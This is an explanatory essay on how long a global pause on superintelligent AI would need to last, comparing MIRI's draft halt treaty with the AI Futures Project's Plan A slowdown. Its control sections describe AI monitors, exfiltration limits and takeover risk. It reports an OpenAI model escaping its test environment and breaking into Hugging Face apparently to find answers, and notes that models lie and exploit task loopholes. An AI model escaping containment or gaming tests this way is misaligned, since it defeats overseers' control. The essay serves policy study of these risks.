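# How Long a Global Pause on AI Would Need to Last, and the Odds of Surviving It

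## What a pause is for and what survival depends on

A global pause on AI is an agreement among governments to temporarily stop the development of AI systems more capable than existing ones. Most proposals focus on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Nobody has built such a system, though several companies are openly trying. People who favour a pause think that superintelligence built soon, with present methods, would probably cause a catastrophe, quite possibly human extinction. They disagree considerably about how long the pause would need to last and whether governments could maintain it for that long.

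### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The resulting system works, but they mostly cannot read its inner workings. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that the field has "little to no understanding of how these systems function" and no robust way of steering them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They regard loss of control as the default outcome of near-term superintelligence. In that outcome, an AI takes power from humans in pursuit of goals that nobody meant it to have, and extinction probably follows.

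In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on a proposal he helped write, Scott Alexander says he thinks present AIs are slightly misaligned but still useful. He expects the problem to get worse as capability rises, because more capable systems will act more independently, scheme more coherently, and have options unlike any they had in training. Guarded data centres and constant monitoring might contain a system about as able as a brilliant human, but he does not think they would contain a superintelligence. Engineers usually fix a system after watching it fail, but that approach may not work here, because after a failure that large there might be nobody able to repair anything.

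The case for a pause requires only a substantial chance that superintelligence will destroy humanity. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, dismiss the stronger claim that it inevitably will. Much depends on whether the alignment methods that roughly work on present systems will carry over to far more capable ones. If they will, a pause would achieve rather little.

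Relying on each developer to be careful leaves a coordination problem, according to MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*: nobody gains from machines that go rogue, but capable AI brings real benefits and no state wants to fall behind its rivals. A country that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. This is why there is interest in an agreement, particularly between the United States and China, which lead the field.

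The main use of the time is research into making superintelligence safe. MIRI would also use it to strengthen international coordination and make critical infrastructure more resilient. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, told Axios' *First look* that delay "gives society more time to prepare". His group wants society to prepare for job losses and the concentration of power as well as loss of control. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with him, describe about ten careful years in which people would solve alignment, share out the power that AI brings, and keep the ability to turn back. Some of this work is political and would remain unfinished even after an early research breakthrough.

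### The terms

A pause is any agreed period in which frontier capability, meaning that of the most capable systems in existence, does not advance. Governments could pause under either of two kinds of agreement. In a halt, they stop all advances in frontier capability, but people keep using existing systems. In a slowdown, they let capability rise under a shared ceiling, which they raise gradually and may keep fixed for some years.

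Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Control means keeping an AI from doing serious harm even if it is not aligned. For example, a controlled but unaligned AI might try to break out of its data centre and fail, while an aligned one would not try. If Alexander is right that control stops working somewhere above the level of top human experts, then a plan can rely on control for a while but still needs alignment before anyone builds superintelligence.

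Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. It matters to a pause because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can watch software or ideas. The chip supply also depends on a few firms. MIRI points out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC fabricates them, using machines that only ASML makes.

Finally, an exit plan describes how the pause ends, covering the route to safe AI, how to test that the AI is ready, and who decides. Barnett and Scher favour a halt that lasts until the field has good reason to be confident that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades of research. But one drawback they list is that a halt is not a complete strategy.

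### What survival depends on

Let N be the time that a safe route to superintelligence needs, and H the time that the agreement holds. Then, roughly:

Survival = P(H ≥ N) × (odds on a prepared restart) + P(H < N) × (odds on an unprepared restart) − (risks during the pause)

P stands for probability, and the odds are the chances that humanity survives once development resumes.

P(H ≥ N) is the chance that the agreement lasts at least as long as the work takes. Nobody knows either length, and comparing best guesses can mislead. Suppose the work is equally likely to take 5, 10 or 30 years, and the agreement is equally likely to hold for 3, 12 or 40, with no link between the two. On average the agreement lasts about 18 years and the work takes 15, but the agreement ends first in four of the nine equally likely combinations. It is also possible that nobody ever finds a safe route, in which case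 no agreement is long enough.

A prepared restart is one that comes after the work is done. The odds of surviving one are still below 100%, because people could misuse even well-aligned systems or go to war over them. If the parties resume early because they mistake an unsafe design for a safe one, that counts as H < N.

In an unprepared restart, development resumes with the work unfinished. This could be better or worse than never having paused. Researchers would have some results, but better chips might have piled up during the pause, and governments that have just fallen out over a treaty are likely to race.

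The risks during the pause include a secret project that breaks the agreement and builds something dangerous, armed conflict over enforcement, and disasters that more advanced AI might have helped prevent. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He argues that these risks mount with every year of delay while the risk from AI falls, until further waiting does more harm than good. He guesses that this point is decades away, not centuries. Barnett and Scher add lock-in, such as a stable global authoritarian regime. They rate that risk as moderate under a halt, and the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low. The formula counts only survival, so it leaves out harms such as later cures and slower growth.

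To take invented numbers, suppose the odds of survival are 90% after a prepared restart and 50% after an unprepared one or with no pause at all, and that the pause itself lowers the odds by 5 percentage points. If the agreement has an even chance of outlasting the work, the odds of survival are 45 + 25 − 5 = 65%, which is 15 points better than not pausing. If that chance is only one in ten, they are 9 + 45 − 5 = 49%, slightly worse than not pausing. On these assumptions, a pause improves the odds when P(H ≥ N), multiplied by the gap between the prepared and unprepared odds, exceeds the risks of the pause. People may therefore oppose a long pause because they think superintelligence is already fairly safe, which makes the gap small, or because they think treaties are flimsy, which makes P(H ≥ N) small.

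N, H and the odds are not independent, so one cannot estimate them separately and multiply. A strict halt keeps every party far from superintelligence, but it may lengthen N by denying researchers more capable systems to study or use for alignment work. A slowdown may shorten N, but it could also shorten H, because every party would be closer to superintelligence and a cheater would have less far to go. Visible progress could help an agreement last, since it gives governments a reason to stay in. Alexander expects that an agreement under which nothing happens for fifty years would probably fall apart.

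The date of a collapse also affects how bad it is. Chips and training methods may keep improving during a pause, so a restart in year twenty would begin with more advanced technology than one in year two. A frightening accident might push governments into an unusually firm agreement and also reveal that the safety problem is harder than people had thought, which would raise both H and N.

### From a six-month letter to a plan for 2040

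The first pause proposal to attract wide attention came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, released an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable system. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), but the leading developers did not pause. In the terms above, the signatories set H at half a year and did not tie it to N.

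The same institute's statement of October 2025 had conditions for ending the prohibition instead of an end date. According to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named a politically broad group of signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. But the statement, at a few lines, was too short to explain who would enforce the prohibition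 or how anyone would establish that scientists agree.

MIRI partly addressed the enforcement question in November 2025, when its governance team published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt and verify it by tracking chips. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the same two countries agree on a slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the project's *AI 2040*, it would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A brought a date back into the discussion, this time with a programme of work. Reed, the Semafor columnist, liked the plan's optimism about growth but thought its politics read a bit like a fairy tale.

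### What exists as of December 2026

No government has adopted any of these proposals. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's name can be confusing because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind.

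The companies have since set deadlines for their promises. Each is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* on 6 December. The White House also has a framework for vetting frontier models before release, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that officials did not plan to publish it and that companies could choose whether to join.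 Congress is considering bills on frontier AI but has passed none.

Washington and Beijing now talk regularly about AI. They held talks in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Days later they announced further meetings and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments said, in nearly identical wording, that the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). According to Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

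Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The only specific point came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military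 AI*, 2026), and no terms for the joint guardrails have been published yet.

None of this is an international limit on frontier development. In MIRI's sketch of a possible path to its treaty, the two countries would first jointly commit not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking chips at home. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits on training that each could verify. The incident channel of September 2026 corresponds to part of the second stage.

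## The case for a halt lasting decades

The people who want the longest halts think humanity would not survive its first serious mistake with superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would kill everyone. If they are right, no one gains by building it first, and governments should halt development at once and wait until the safety work is done, whether that takes five years or fifty.

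MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement of November 2025, broadly shares this view but does not base its case for the policy on it. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and MIRI argues that even this is far too high to accept. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The argument also depends on a halt removing a good part of the 10% risk without adding comparable dangers.

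MIRI accepts that bans are normally a poor tool, but it doubts that the usual way of handling a dangerous technology, building defences and adapting, would work for AI. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be much easier to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have capable AI before defenders finish repairing critical systems.

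### How the draft agreement would work

MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably reach the present frontier within a couple of years. The draft therefore starts with these two countries and aims to bring in nearly every other. Members may keep AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members may not buy chips or the machines that make them.

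The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could later admit other members. Under it, a technical body would run inspections and keep the rules up to date. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares had proposed a fifteen-member council that decided most matters by majority vote. MIRI's later version gives each of the two leading powers a veto. Over several decades, either country could use its veto to stop the limits from being loosened, but also to stop them from being tightened.

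The main limits are on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
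| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low enough that they would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The 2023 open letter asked developers not to go beyond GPT-4, whereas MIRI would limit new models to less than a tenth of the computation used to train it. People could keep using larger existing models, many of which are freely downloadable and so couldn't be recalled. But the ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP would stop anyone from improving those models much.

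MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so MIRI proposes limiting computation instead. The team describes its numbers as best guesses. The technical body could authorise exceptions for uses such as safety evaluations, medical systems and self-driving cars.

To enforce the limits, governments need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Running at half their peak speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, enough to reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with a permitted private cluster could therefore train small models, but training a banned one would be impractical.

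MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 and expects those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At declared sites, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running models does, at least with 2025 methods, so requiring slow cables would be one safeguard. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off. The council could also cap chip production to stop any country from stockpiling chips for a quick restart.

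### Why research has to stop too

Limits on computation alone would not stay effective for decades. MIRI cites a historical estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, as researchers find better algorithms. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, ten more years of that trend would reduce the requirement to about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which monitoring begins. In principle, 16 H100s could then train the model in around thirty hours. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is thought to have cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

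The draft therefore restricts research, which is its most controversial part. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. The technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prohibit. MIRI calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and says it supports these only because it sees no other way to stop progress.

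Enforcement would depend on watching people as well as machines. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might well expose a large secret project, but it is much less likely to expose three people with an unusual idea and ordinary computers. MIRI acknowledges that such small efforts would be harder to catch. There would be more of them the longer the halt lasted.

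### What happens when somebody cheats

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Members would presume that any unauthorised development that broke the training limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove the violator's intent.

A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. But the draft requires consensus for such an order, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would then have to rely on their own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum by members.

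If the council confirmed a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They could do the same to non-members. Every member would promise in advance not to treat any such proportionate action as aggression. MIRI's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these attacks are weak evidence that China or the United States would tolerate a strike on its data centres.

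The agreement would have no end date, but its members would review it every three years. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The remaining members could still act against it after it left. MIRI accepts that such rules can fail, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

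### Why prepare for decades

MIRI says governments should be ready for a long wait because nobody knows how hard alignment is. It does not predict that the safety work will take decades. It thinks a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but "it also might not be enough".

In the previous section's invented example, the work is equally likely to take 5, 10 or 30 years. A five-year agreement would be long enough in one of those three cases, a ten-year agreement in two, and an agreement that can last thirty years in all three. Governments could end the thirty-year agreement early if the work went well, whereas a short agreement might expire just when its members had stopped trusting each other. I think this is the right kind of argument for planning under uncertainty.

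Even if the work finished early, the consensus rule would keep the halt in place until both the United States and China agreed that the work was done. A cautious government could hold out for years after the other was satisfied, so a rule meant to prevent the halt from being relaxed too soon would sometimes also delay a justified relaxation.

MIRI points to failures on easier problems as evidence that alignment is hard. Users can still talk leading models into giving answers that developers tried to prevent, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite efforts to train this out of them. These failures are good evidence that developers have not solved alignment, but much weaker evidence of how long a solution would take, which is what the case for a halt lasting decades depends on.

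Political problems are another reason for a long halt. MIRI expects that leaders would want "at least years" to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power, even if researchers solved alignment quickly. This favours delay in general more than a complete halt, since a slowdown would also give governments time to adapt and might show them more clearly what they were adapting to.

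### Why not wait and pause later?

MIRI argues that governments should not wait until the danger is closer to stop AI development, even though present systems are useful and have not caused a catastrophe. Its first reason is that nobody would know when to stop, because the field cannot reliably predict at what point AI will acquire dangerous abilities. Stopping too early would forgo some years of benefits, but the harm from stopping too late may be irreversible, so MIRI would set the limits well below the level at which it expects danger.

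Its second answer is that governments need only prevent training while no dangerous model exists, but once someone has trained one, they must also control how people run it. That means far more intrusive monitoring of ordinary computer use. A model that could do AI research would be especially troublesome, because it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on chips. MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously have this ability. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that judgement is a weak basis for an agreement signed now, though the same progress strengthens the argument against waiting.

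Delaying a halt would also make it harder to verify. Chips will spread to more places. MIRI thinks secret data centres probably did not exist on a large scale in 2025, but governments that come to see AI as decisive may build them. Once that has happened, inspectors can never be sure they have found everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and advise against smaller first steps that only preserve the option of a later shutdown. In a note to their draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes the situation as "already clearly out-of-hand" and unlikely to become much clearer in time. MIRI's governance team, by contrast, has sketched a gradual route through transparency measures and limited commitments, because it sees no political will for the full agreement yet. By the team's own argument, every year spent on that route makes the final agreement harder to verify.

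### A halt cannot last forever

Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the strongest supporters of a halt, do not think it could be permanent. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, also from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer, "No. Some other off-ramp will be needed." They expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or that some rogue actor would get around the ban.

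Allowing safety research during a halt may shorten the halt. Scientists who study existing models might learn how to design AI deliberately instead of growing it by training. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a partial understanding to come long before a full one, and think it would be enough to build more efficient systems but not to align them.

They would not want a permanent ban even if it were possible. They guess it would require draconian control over what people think and do, and they hope humanity's descendants will one day explore the stars. Their preferred way to end the halt is to use the time to make human researchers much more intelligent.

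MIRI describes a scenario late in a halt in which leaders suspect that a secret project is close to superintelligence. They would have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The value of the halt would then depend on how much safety work had been done.

### What it would cost

The MIRI team concedes that under a halt the world would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses. Most of these harms would grow with the length of the halt. If more advanced AI would have produced a cure for some disease, a thirty-year halt would mean many more deaths from it than a five-year one.

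The team also admits that governments could abuse the powers needed to enforce a halt, such as tracking researchers and controlling large computing facilities. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because it expects between one and ten people to control the most powerful technology in history if a private company builds an aligned superintelligence first. It suggests that shared international control, narrow legal authority and openness could limit abuse under a halt. The comparison is reasonable, but a government that keeps such powers for decades has more opportunities to misuse them, and the people who designed the safeguards will have left office long before the halt ends.

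### Plan S and longer halts

The AI Futures Project mainly recommends a slowdown, called Plan A, but it also outlined a halt, called Plan S. Under Plan S, frontier capability would stop advancing for at least three to five years. Developers would then proceed to top-expert-level AI, which is at least as capable as the best human experts but short of superintelligence, and eventually to superintelligence. Progress would be much slower than in Plan A, which reaches the expert level in about five years.

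Plan S has a shorter minimum than the halt MIRI is preparing for, and it assumes that development will resume. Its attraction is simplicity, because regulators have to enforce only one rule during the halt, that nobody trains a more capable model. Under Plan A they must repeatedly judge whether the next step up is safe, and one bad judgement could be fatal. Plan S only postpones those judgements, and its critics worry that the agreement might collapse before researchers had learned much from better systems.

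The AI Futures Project is not certain which plan is better. In an online discussion of its scenario, one author from the project called Plan S "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A". But the project worked out Plan S in much less detail than Plan A and left its ending open.

Some people close to the project want much more time. A staff member of Lightcone, an organisation that helped to produce the scenario, agreed that their preference could be described as a version of Plan S that tries to gain more than 25 years. The staff member would also consider a variant in which governments heavily restrict computing power but let research on algorithms continue, and guessed that this alone would often gain 15 to 30 years. MIRI's reasoning about algorithms suggests that the upper end of that range is optimistic, unless the shortage of chips greatly slows research.

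Another participant in the discussion proposed dismantling the chip industry by destroying the factories and many of the existing chips. If the agreement later failed, countries might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would leave time to negotiate a new one. This participant would be content to wait a century, arguing that the world has tended to become more peaceful and democratic, and that the United States and China might by then get along as well as France and Germany do today. MIRI had also considered decommissioning the chips and agreed that this would give other countries far longer to respond to a violation, but it decided that monitoring could work well enough to let people keep the benefits of existing AI.

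One of the scenario's writers thought the proposal might be as good as Plan A, but worried about secret projects. If the world had destroyed nearly all of its chips, a hidden stock of 100,000 could give its owner a decisive lead, though the same stock would matter little in a world full of data centres.

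## The case for a ten-year slowdown with a pause at expert level

The AI Futures Project agrees with MIRI that a race to superintelligence would probably end badly, but it doubts that a halt would last until humans had solved alignment on their own. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would let AI improve slowly and in public until it matched the best human experts. They would then pause development and have those AIs work on the remaining safety problems. The plan is meant to shorten N, the time the safety work needs, so that the work could be finished while a plausible agreement still held. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

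Plan A is a recommendation, but it is written as a story with dates, and many readers took it for a forecast. The authors chose to have the United States make good decisions in the story. Other countries behave as the authors think they really would, including cheating when it benefits them, according to Astral Codex Ten. The authors give only a 5–20% chance that anything like Plan A will happen, as Kokotajlo's interviewers report in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

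Richard Ngo, who had helped to critique drafts of the plan, complained that its advice was hard to separate from its predictions, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a collection of responses on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that the main policies are recommendations and everything else is a prediction of what would follow from them. In the story, for example, the United States shares its AI wealth with foreigners but gives them less than it gives its own citizens. Plan A recommends sharing the wealth, but with more going to foreigners than in the story.

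### The timetable

| Period | What happens under Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI keeps improving and becomes the main issue in the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, then halt development for about six months while they set up monitoring |
| 2030 to mid-2030s | Companies build more capable AI under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate |
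| Mid-2030s to 2040 | Development pauses at top-expert-level AI |
| 2040 or later | Superintelligence, if alignment is ready |

Without the deal, AI in the scenario would reach expert level in 2030 and superintelligence about two months later. Plan A delays expert-level AI by around five years, then extends the two-month gap to about five years. Researchers would therefore have the most capable AI assistants that Plan A treats as controllable for roughly half of the extra time.

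The end date is the least firm part of the timetable. If researchers have not solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely. Alexander writes in his Astral Codex Ten essay that the scenario moves quickly to superintelligence in 2040 mostly for the sake of the story, and that if trustworthy AIs said they needed until 2100, people should give them that long.

He can be so relaxed about the date because governments would first give their expert-level AIs the final say over a few decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, once they were very confident that those AIs were aligned. Elected and other leaders would keep control of ordinary policy. Alexander thinks this would remove most of the danger in waiting longer, since neither a war nor a broken treaty could then easily force a restart. It would also require enormous trust, and governments might be unable to reverse it. Ngo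 would prefer a slower handover than the one in the story, and thezvi notes that the people behind the plan would too.

### The four principles

The first principle is to buy time. The parties would ban intelligence explosions, in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs, which then do the research faster still. Capability would keep rising, but at roughly the pace of the past two decades. In the scenario, governments also try to get most of the gains from larger training runs instead of new designs. Kokotajlo suspects that new designs cause more of the misalignment risk than larger training runs do, because they can break safety methods that worked on the old ones.

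The second principle, total research transparency, is more radical. Companies would do research and training in data centres separate from those that serve customers. Customers would keep most of their privacy, but the research centres' activity logs would be public, including the code, the training methods and the goals developers were trying to instil. Anyone could rent computing time there and run experiments on the latest models.

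The trained models themselves would stay secret, because a thief could use them to start a secret project and terrorists could strip out their safeguards. The proposal is to limit all data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up around two terabytes and could leak out at that rate in just over three weeks. A model 300 times larger would take nearly twenty years. The limit therefore protects the giant models of the 2030s much better than smaller ones.

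If companies published their research, each would have less to gain from finding a more efficient design first, because every rival could copy it at once. At present, a company can keep such a design secret and pull ahead. One such design might let AIs reason in streams of numbers instead of readable text, which would make them cheaper to run but much harder to monitor. Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning, but as long as discoveries can be kept secret, each company has a motive to develop this design before its rivals do.

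Total transparency would also let secret projects copy the discoveries. Kokotajlo and his co-authors guess that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to these projects, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed facilities and could not leave. They accept the leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and outsiders can only criticise a regulator's decision if they can see the evidence. Some of the co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he does not trust ordinary auditors, although he thinks total transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

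The third principle is to spread AI widely, so that several companies in several countries have systems of similar ability. The first two principles would largely achieve this, since laggards can catch up when the leaders move slowly and publish their methods. The aim is to prevent any company or president from commanding the only army of capable AIs. The last principle is that progress should be reversible, which mainly means that the parties could destroy data centres built after the deal if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo ranks the principles in roughly this order of importance.

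### How each side would check the other

The plan assumes that the United States and China do not trust each other at all, so it needs an agreement that neither could profitably break. Astral Codex Ten describes three steps. In the first, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. The few companies that design or make these chips are all in the two countries or in places that depend on them, so governments could order the factories to sell only to licensed buyers and send inspectors to check.

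The second step is to find the existing chips. Most sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city, and sales records would help to trace the rest. The project estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of them. Finally, the chips go to licensed data centres, where each country can watch what the other is doing. In the project's worst case, China hides the remaining 1.5% and trains a military AI on them. The project calculates that this would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

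The monitoring equipment is not ready. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop, and Kokotajlo says 6 to 18 months with a crash programme. Kokotajlo estimates the initial cost at several billion dollars and thinks monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. He also points out that the two countries could start without any new technology, by sending people to confirm by touch that the chips were cold and switched off. This would be extremely expensive, because the chips could not serve customers while switched off. Most of that business could continue with simple devices that let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones.

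Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. Other countries would see the results and object if they were alarmed. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops an AI able to learn continuously on the job, which might make it much more capable while breaking the usual safety methods. American officials would read about the work in the public logs and ask China to stop it. If China refused, they could threaten tariffs or other penalties, and in an extreme case the destruction of the new data centres. MIRI's draft would set most of its limits in advance. Plan A is more flexible, but it leaves more to bargaining between rivals.

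Alexander argues that China has reason to sign because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in computing power. Americans who do not fear losing control of AI might still want a deal to stop one company or one president from controlling superintelligence. But Kokotajlo doubts that China's leaders would accept a deal today, because he thinks they are not very worried about losing control of AI and still expect to win in the long run.

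### Why stop at the level of top experts

An AI at this level would do the work of a top expert in basically every profession, but faster and more cheaply, and there could be billions of copies.

One argument for pausing at expert level is that developers could control an expert-level AI even if it were misaligned. Human experts could still judge whether its work was sound, which they could not reliably do for a superintelligence. Several AIs made by different companies would watch everything it did and pass anything suspicious to people. Other AIs, trained to misbehave, would keep attacking the monitoring system so that engineers could fix the holes these attacks exposed. Guards would search everyone entering or leaving the site for storage devices. If an AI escaped, the plan is to be ready to bargain with it before treating it as an enemy.

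During a recent hacking test, an OpenAI model well short of expert level used unknown software flaws to get out of its test environment, then broke into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. Kokotajlo cites the incident as a sign that nobody can really control AI now. The far stronger defences in Plan A might still work, but someone would have to build them and prove that they worked before AI reached expert level. They would also have to hold against an AI's best skills, since a system might surpass every human hacker while still lagging behind in most professions. Plan A's partial answer is to build deliberately misaligned AIs under tight security and measure how well they can hack and manipulate people.

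Stopping earlier would be safer in this respect, but researchers would have less capable AIs to help them. Kokotajlo thinks humans alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade. In his plan, humans first use control, cleaner training data and studies of the models' inner workings to produce expert-level AIs that are honest in normal conditions, though perhaps not in all conditions. A vast number of these AIs would then search for something more reliable, such as new kinds of AI whose behaviour mathematicians could prove things about. The plan's largest technical assumption is that AIs can do this work.

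The other attraction of this level is economic. The human population grows by around 1% a year, but a population of AIs and robots could double once or twice a year as factories made more chips and machines. When AIs and robots do most of the work, the economy grows almost as fast as their population. In the scenario, growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments later limit it to one doubling a year because they fear faster growth would be destabilising. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. A payment to every citizen begins in 2033 at $25,000 a year and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

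thezvi calls these extraordinary figures too optimistic but not crazy. Even if they are wrong, the plan needs only enough growth for governments and voters to see a benefit in staying, and each year of growth would give both sides more to lose from a breakdown. Kokotajlo expects the change to be "very bewildering and scary" for the people who live through it. He would accept a slower plan if he thought it would last, partly because it would give them longer to adjust.

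### Why not go slower

Astral Codex Ten argues for getting results within a decade or two because several dangers increase with time: the agreement may fall apart, a secret project may succeed, and better chips and algorithms may eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on no more equipment than a university has. A slowdown also lets the parties adjust their speed to stay ahead of any secret project, which would catch up with them during a halt.

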